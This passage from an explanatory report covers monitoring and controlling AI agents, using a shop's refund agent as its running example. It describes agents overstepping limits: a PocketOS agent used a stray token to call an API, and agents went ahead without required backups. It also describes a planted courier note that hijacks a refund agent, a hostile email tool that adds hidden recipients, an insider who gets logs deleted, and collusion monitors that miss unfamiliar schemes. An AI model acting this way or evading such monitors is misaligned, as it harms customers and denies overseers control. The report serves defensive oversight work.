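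For less serious failures, Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, modelled on NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems. It could collect near misses and errors that the press ignores, but it would not provide a failure rate. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns against using its reports to estimate how often such problems occur.

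## What should be monitored, and how much can it catch?

A company that runs an agent can look for failures itself instead of waiting for a customer or a reporter to find them. It needs a record of what the agent did and a way to pick out the harmful actions, which are usually very rare.

### Why an agent's messages are not enough

Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that her $80 refund is on its way. The message is polite and matches the shop's policy, so a filter that reads only messages would pass it. But the agent might have requested a payment of $800, or sent the request twice. The shop can detect either error only by recording the payment requests and the payment provider's replies.

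Even the agent's own request can differ from what the tool does. With postmark-mcp, the model called the tool to send an ordinary email and the tool added a hidden recipient, so only the mail service's records would show the extra copy. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools may operate outside an agent's monitoring boundary, and recommends several independent monitors that compare the agent's reports with system logs.

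Checking only whether a task was completed can also miss failures. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on file changes, uploads and database queries that each required a protective step, such as making a backup first. Of 50 runs in which the protective step failed and the agent went ahead without it, 39 still completed the user's task, so a check of the final result would have passed them. Telling the agent about the problem did not reliably fix it. In a follow-up study, agents in 68 runs kept planning unprotected operations after genuine feedback that the protection was missing.

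Companies that divide work among agents need records that link the agents' actions. Chu describes a help-desk agent that passes a contaminated summary to a billing agent. Someone who checks only one agent's records sees routine tickets or routine refunds. The fault becomes visible when the two sets of records share a case number and show what one agent passed to the other.

### An action log for one disputed refund

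Suppose the shop's accountant questions an $80 refund for a jacket. The order record says the courier delivered it on 2 March, and the customer claimed on 12 April, 41 days later. The shop's limit is thirty days. A useful log entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sources read | Order record 6038; customer's email of 12 April; courier note reading "redelivered 28 March" |
| Tool and inputs | Refund tool; order 6038; $80; original card |
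| Credential | Refund agent's token, valid for refunds up to $100 |
| Person responsible | Head of customer service |
| Approval | None; the shop requires it only above $100 |
| Result | Payment provider accepted the refund and returned a reference number |
| Reversible | No, unless the customer agrees to pay again |

The entry also needs a time and a case number. The entry shows the accountant that the agent had a reason to treat the claim as fifteen days old. If the courier confirms the second delivery, the refund was correct and the order record is out of date. If the courier knows nothing about a second delivery, somebody may have planted the note. Without the "sources read" field, the payment would look like a simple breach of policy.

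The log does not prove that the note caused the payment. The model might have misread the date in the order record and ignored the note. Rerunning the case with and without the note would help settle this.

The shop must keep the note as the agent saw it, because somebody could edit it later. Dehghantanha recommends recording the version and source of each retrieved document, along with a hash of each tool's inputs and results. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. It can show that a document differs from the one the agent read, but it can't restore the original, so the shop also needs to keep a copy for as long as a customer might dispute the refund. That copy contains personal data, which is a reason to restrict access to the log and delete old entries. The log should name the credential but never contain the secret itself.

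Naming a responsible person in advance matters because many people contribute to an agent's action. Chu traces an action from the developer through the operator and the user to the agent and its tools, and notes that no single one of them is obviously to blame. In the jacket case, the head of customer service can change the rule that allowed the payment, even though she did not make the payment herself.

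Chu would also have each log entry list any saved notes the agent used and the session that created them, to help investigate problems involving memory. For investigations involving suppliers, the entry should also give the version of each tool. A shop that used postmark-mcp could then work out which emails went through the hostile release. Existing software may record less than this. Chu cites a benchmark in which every framework tested lost at least 30% of the evidence needed to trace causes, although that figure is second-hand.

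The Australian Signals Directorate concedes that agents' long chains of reasoning produce very large, often repetitive logs, which makes the useful signals hard to extract. Instead of recording everything in full, an operator could keep full entries for tools that take actions and shorter ones for reads. The shorter entries must still identify what the agent read, or the accountant would never learn of the courier's note.

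### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The agent should not write its own log. The software that runs its tools can create each entry and send it to a separate machine that accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. Dehghantanha calls for append-only logs that neither agents nor their tools can modify.

The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a company that lets an agent install software updates and gives it broad write access. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The guidance recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

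An administrator who controls the log machine could still rewrite the record. Hash chaining makes this easier to detect. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every link after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain without being detected, unless the company regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party.

These measures protect existing log entries, but they can't add missing ones. At PocketOS, the agent found a stray token and used it to call the hosting company's API. A log kept only by the agent's approved tools could have missed such a call, but the hosting company's records would include it. The refund shop should therefore compare its log every day with the payment provider's list of refunds and investigate any refund that appears only on the provider's list.

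### Measures to compute from the log

Dehghantanha proposes eight measures of an agent's security, several of which come directly from such logs. Suppose the shop runs four tests on its refund agent, whose role covers refunds and emails but not changes to customers' contact details.

| Test | What the agent does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim | Looks up the order, refunds $80 | Both actions comply |
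| Late claim | Looks up the order, refunds $120 | The refund breaks policy |
| Hostile courier note | Looks up the order, reads the note, changes the customer's email address, refunds $300 | The last two actions break policy, and the address change is outside the agent's role |
| Missing parcel | Looks up the order, emails the courier | Both actions comply |

The four tests contain ten actions, three of which break policy. The results below use a few extra invented figures, explained after the table.

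| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action rate | Share of tests with at least one violation | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Policy adherence rate | Share of actions that comply with policy | 7 of 10, or 70% |
| Out-of-role action rate | Share of actions outside the agent's role | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| Privilege-escalation distance | Fewest steps from an outsider's text to a privileged action | 2 |
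| Time to contain | Time from the start of an incident until somebody or something stops it | Median of 13 minutes |
| Retrieval risk score | Riskiness of what the agent read, weighted by how much it relied on each item | 0.52 |
| Cost-exploit susceptibility | Average cost an attacker can run up in a set period | $4 an hour |
| Patch half-life | Time until half the vulnerable copies are fixed | 5 days |

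For time to contain, suppose staff stopped the agent 20 minutes after the violation in the late-claim test and 6 minutes after the first violation in the hostile-note test. This time is measured from the incident, not the alert, so slow detection worsens the shop's result.

The shop can use the retrieval risk score in the hostile-note test. The score weights each document's risk by how much the agent relied on it. If the shop gives the order record a risk of 0.1 and the courier's note 0.8, and estimates that the agent relied 40% on the record and 60% on the note, the score is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. The shop could require approval for scores above some threshold, but reliance is hard to measure. Dehghantanha suggests estimating it from how often the answer cites each document, or how much attention the model gives it.

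The cost measure covers running costs such as computing and API calls. If three repeats of an attack cost the shop $2, $3 and $7 in an hour, the average is $4. This leaves out the $300 refund unless the shop decides to include it. If 40 copies of the agent have a faulty connector, and 31 still have it after three days and 20 after five, the patch half-life is five days.

Twenty more harmless lookups during these tests would raise the agent's policy adherence from 70% to 90% but leave its unsafe action rate at 50%. A supplier that reports only the share of compliant actions can therefore make an agent look safer by counting more lookups.

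The unsafe action rate depends on which tests the shop chooses, so it does not forecast failures in ordinary use. It is better for comparing versions of one agent, but small samples make even those comparisons unreliable. Dehghantanha gives the example of running 100 trials for each type of attack and blocking an update if the rate rises by more than two percentage points. At a true rate of 10%, the difference between two such sets of trials has a standard error of about four points, so chance alone would often trigger the block. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 1,800 trials of each version.

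### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and ten of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take about 34 hours of work a day.

| False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
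|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would reduce the total from 1,009 alerts to about 109, which would take less than four hours to review. Catching every harmful action while leaving the false-alarm rate at 0.1% would add only one alert to the original 1,009, but that tenth harmful action might be the one that matters most. In practice, making a monitor less sensitive usually reduces both false alarms and real alerts, so the company may have to miss more harmful actions to get fewer false alarms.

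The company can also monitor only the actions that look irreversible. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of tool calls did, which would be 8,000 of the million. If eight of the ten harmful actions were among them, the same monitor would raise about seven real alerts and eight false ones. Reviewers could examine all fifteen carefully. The company would need some other protection against the two harmful actions outside this group, such as the ability to undo them.

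Some harm is visible only across many actions. Chu describes behaviour that drifts over hundreds of interactions without an anomaly at any one step. For example, the refund agent might gradually go from accepting 1% of late claims in January to 3% in June, with a plausible reason for each payment. A monitor that judges one action at a time would miss this trend, but monthly totals would reveal it.

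### Why irreversible actions need a check beforehand

Even a perfect alert about a bank transfer is of little use if the money has already gone. Ma and colleagues likewise point out that checking private records and sensitive files after they are uploaded cannot undo the disclosure. A six-minute containment time may be fine for a wrong order record, which staff can correct, but it would not stop a transfer that takes seconds.

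The check also has to come immediately before the action. An agent may plan a database query while its user has permission to run it, then run it after an administrator has withdrawn that permission. A file may change after a scanner has approved it. Ma and colleagues therefore built ARGUS, which keeps a list of required protections separate from the agent's plan and checks them again at the moment of action. Every route to the action passes through the same check, even if the agent changes its plan.

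In 576 scheduled runs with these checks, the researchers observed no action that lacked its required protection. Tests without the checks produced 97 such actions. The researchers designed both the system and the tests, so the result shows that the approach can work, but not that it would catch everything elsewhere. The approach also works only where someone can state the required protection precisely, such as "back up the file before changing it".

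False alarms do more harm when checks run before an action, because they delay a customer's payment instead of adding an item to a reviewer's queue. At the 0.1% rate, checking all million actions in advance would hold up about 1,000 legitimate ones a day. Fixed rules, such as a refund limit, avoid most of these delays in ordinary cases because they produce the same result every time. For actions that need judgement, a delay can sometimes make an otherwise irreversible action reversible, as with Railway's 48-hour wait before it permanently deletes storage.

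### What is known about real monitors' error rates

The 90% and 0.1% in this example are invented. Few error rates seem to have been published for monitors of agents' actions in everyday use. Most measured rates come from test collections, and many are for detecting hostile text rather than harmful actions. Chen and colleagues' small detector had a false-alarm rate of 1.35%, which would produce 13,500 false alarms per million harmless pages, though the rate might be lower on ordinary pages than on the test pages.

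Detection rates also fall when attacks change, as SnapGuard's did once attackers revised their pop-ups. Chu reports a similar weakness in monitors that use a model's internal activity to detect secret cooperation between agents. On familiar schemes, the monitors perfectly separated agents that were cooperating from those that weren't, but they did substantially worse on unfamiliar ones. A supplier's claim of 90% detection therefore means little unless the supplier also describes the attacks and says whether the attacker could adapt.

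A company can measure its monitor's false-alarm rate fairly easily, because staff review the alerts and most turn out to be false. Measuring what the monitor misses is much harder. In the example, it misses one harmful action for every million actions taken, so checking 10,000 unflagged actions at random would almost certainly find none. Random audits work for common errors, such as wrong refunds at a rate of 0.5%, but not for events this rare.

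Staging incidents is another way to estimate how much a monitor catches. Dehghantanha recommends regular drills in which staff set off a safe but detectable failure and time the response. If the monitor catches 18 of 20 staged incidents, its measured detection rate is 90%, but the true rate for similar incidents could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. Real incidents may also differ from the staged ones, particularly if the same team designs both the monitor and the drills.

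### What human approval adds

Asking a person to approve each risky action works only if the person considers the request. There appears to be no good direct measure of how often people approve agents' actions without reading them. Experienced users of Claude Code often skip approvals altogether, but this doesn't show how carefully they review the requests they do answer. A high approval rate is also ambiguous, because if 99% of requests are fine, a careful reviewer will approve nearly as many as someone who reads none of them.

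A company could tell them apart by occasionally including a harmless test request that a careful reviewer should refuse. The results would apply to its own staff and its own approval screen.

Christodorescu and colleagues examine eleven real attacks on agents and identify a person as a weak link in two. In most of the others, the agent had too much access or let data flow where it should not. The eleven attacks are illustrations, not a random sample, but they suggest that better human reviewers would fail to stop many attacks.

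Reviewers also run out of time. Approving all 8,000 irreversible actions in the earlier example, at thirty seconds each, would take about 67 hours a day, or more than eight full shifts. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* also reports that agents can act faster than humans can review. The company therefore has to decide which actions a person should review.

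The Australian Signals Directorate advises sorting actions by their likely impact and by whether anyone can reverse them. The system's designers or operators should decide when approval is necessary, and the agent should not. For the refund agent, these rules might look like this:

| Action | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Looking up an order | Nobody beforehand; the log records it |
| Refunding a small amount to the original card | The payment system, which enforces the limit |
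| Refunding a large amount or a late claim | A member of staff |
| Changing where refunds go | A member of staff, after contacting the customer at the old address |
| Deleting customer records or logs | Two members of staff, followed by a delay |

The person approving a late refund needs to see the order, the delivery dates and the courier's note. The agent's summary is not enough, because a hijacked agent could describe a bad payment as routine. Dehghantanha recommends showing the reviewer the exact request and the retrieved text behind it. If two delivery dates conflicted, the reviewer could then see the conflict and ask the courier about it.

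The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests having several agents approve moderate-risk actions and adding a person for high-stakes ones. This could save reviewers time, provided the second agent uses a different model or has different information, such as direct access to the courier's records.

### What the receiving system can check

Owners of the systems that agents contact can also monitor the agents' activity, but they need to know whom to ask about a problem, as the Medicare case showed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to make it as easy as possible for others to identify their agents' activity, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*.

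Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, is one way to do this. Like Visa's protocol for shopping agents, it uses signed requests. The agent's operator publishes the public key on its own website. Each request includes an expiry time and that web address, so any site can fetch the key and check the signature.

A verified identity gives the site somebody to contact and lets it set limits for each operator. A limit of one request every ten seconds would allow 8,640 requests a day, compared with the more than 200,000 that agents sent for US Department of Education data. The limit would not affect agents that don't declare themselves. Like the payment protocols, a signature also doesn't show whether the agent is following its user's wishes.

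Unusual sequences of actions can reveal problems whether or not an agent declares itself. Changing an order's price and then refunding it is suspicious even if each step is allowed, and so is one customer trying to cancel bookings that belong to several others. Speed is a weaker sign, because an agent that makes forty requests at three in the morning may look like an intruder compared with people but ordinary compared with other agents. Having agents declare themselves could therefore reduce false alarms as well as simplify complaints.

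The main privacy objection is that a signature could let websites track people. If millions of users share one operator's key, the key reveals only which company's assistant they use. Somebody who runs an open-source assistant at home may be its only user, so their key would identify them on every site they visit, including health sites. Sites have little need for such a key when a visitor is only reading, so they could reserve identity checks for actions such as changing a booking, where the user has to log in anyway.

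Competition is harder to deal with because any mark that lets a site recognise an agent also lets it block that agent. A shop could turn away agents that compare prices, or admit only its own assistant. The banks that refuse outside agents have a commercial motive as well as security reasons. If a few large companies run the lists of approved agents, they could keep smaller rivals off them. Sites would probably get more honest declarations if declared agents could do at least as much as undeclared ones.

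### What governments advise

The most detailed official advice is the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in four other countries. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced it on 1 May. On 20 August, the NCSC added interim advice after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

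| Subject | Joint guidance, May 2026 | NCSC interim advice, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to act | Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks only | Decide how much the use requires, and add controls to match |
| Monitoring | All operations, including internal processes | Treat agent activity like user activity |
| Identity | A separate cryptographic identity for each agent | A separate identity, recognisable to outsiders |
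| Human control | Approval before high-impact actions | Choose the level of oversight before deployment |
| Stopping an agent | Live interruption, and automatic limits after unexpected behaviour | Ability to halt all autonomous activity immediately |

Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, describes the NCSC's three levels of human oversight. In Heaton's account, a human is "in the loop" when the agent only suggests actions, "on the loop" when the agent needs approval for each step, and "out of the loop" when the agent acts alone. Engineers more often use "on the loop" for a person who watches and can step in, so a company should write down what its reviewer does instead of relying on the label.

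Both documents recommend that somebody be able to stop an agent quickly, which is also the aim of the banks planning kill switches. Organisations need staff to follow the NCSC's advice and monitor agents as they would users. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx, quoted by Professional Security, says nobody budgets for this part. He compares an agent to "a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission". His company sells security products, but the expected number of false alarms supports his point.

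NIST publishes a general catalogue of security controls for computer systems and is preparing versions for particular uses of AI. The proposed versions include one for single agents and another for groups of agents. These could be easier for a company to audit against than broad advice, because an auditor can check whether a particular control is in place.

The joint guidance advises keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is much stricter than current practice. Banks already use agents for payments, which are hard to describe that way. The caution is reasonable while so little is known about how many harmful actions monitors miss. However, the guidance sets no target for detection or false alarms, so a company could follow its monitoring advice and still miss half of all harmful actions.

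Deciding which actions are low-risk is also difficult. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes a separate NCSC framework for rating actions that agents might take to defend a network. The safest are often those that advise a person and change nothing directly. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says more research is needed on how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are safe enough to count as such. A small refund may look low-risk, but an agent that issues ten thousand of them could cause a large loss.
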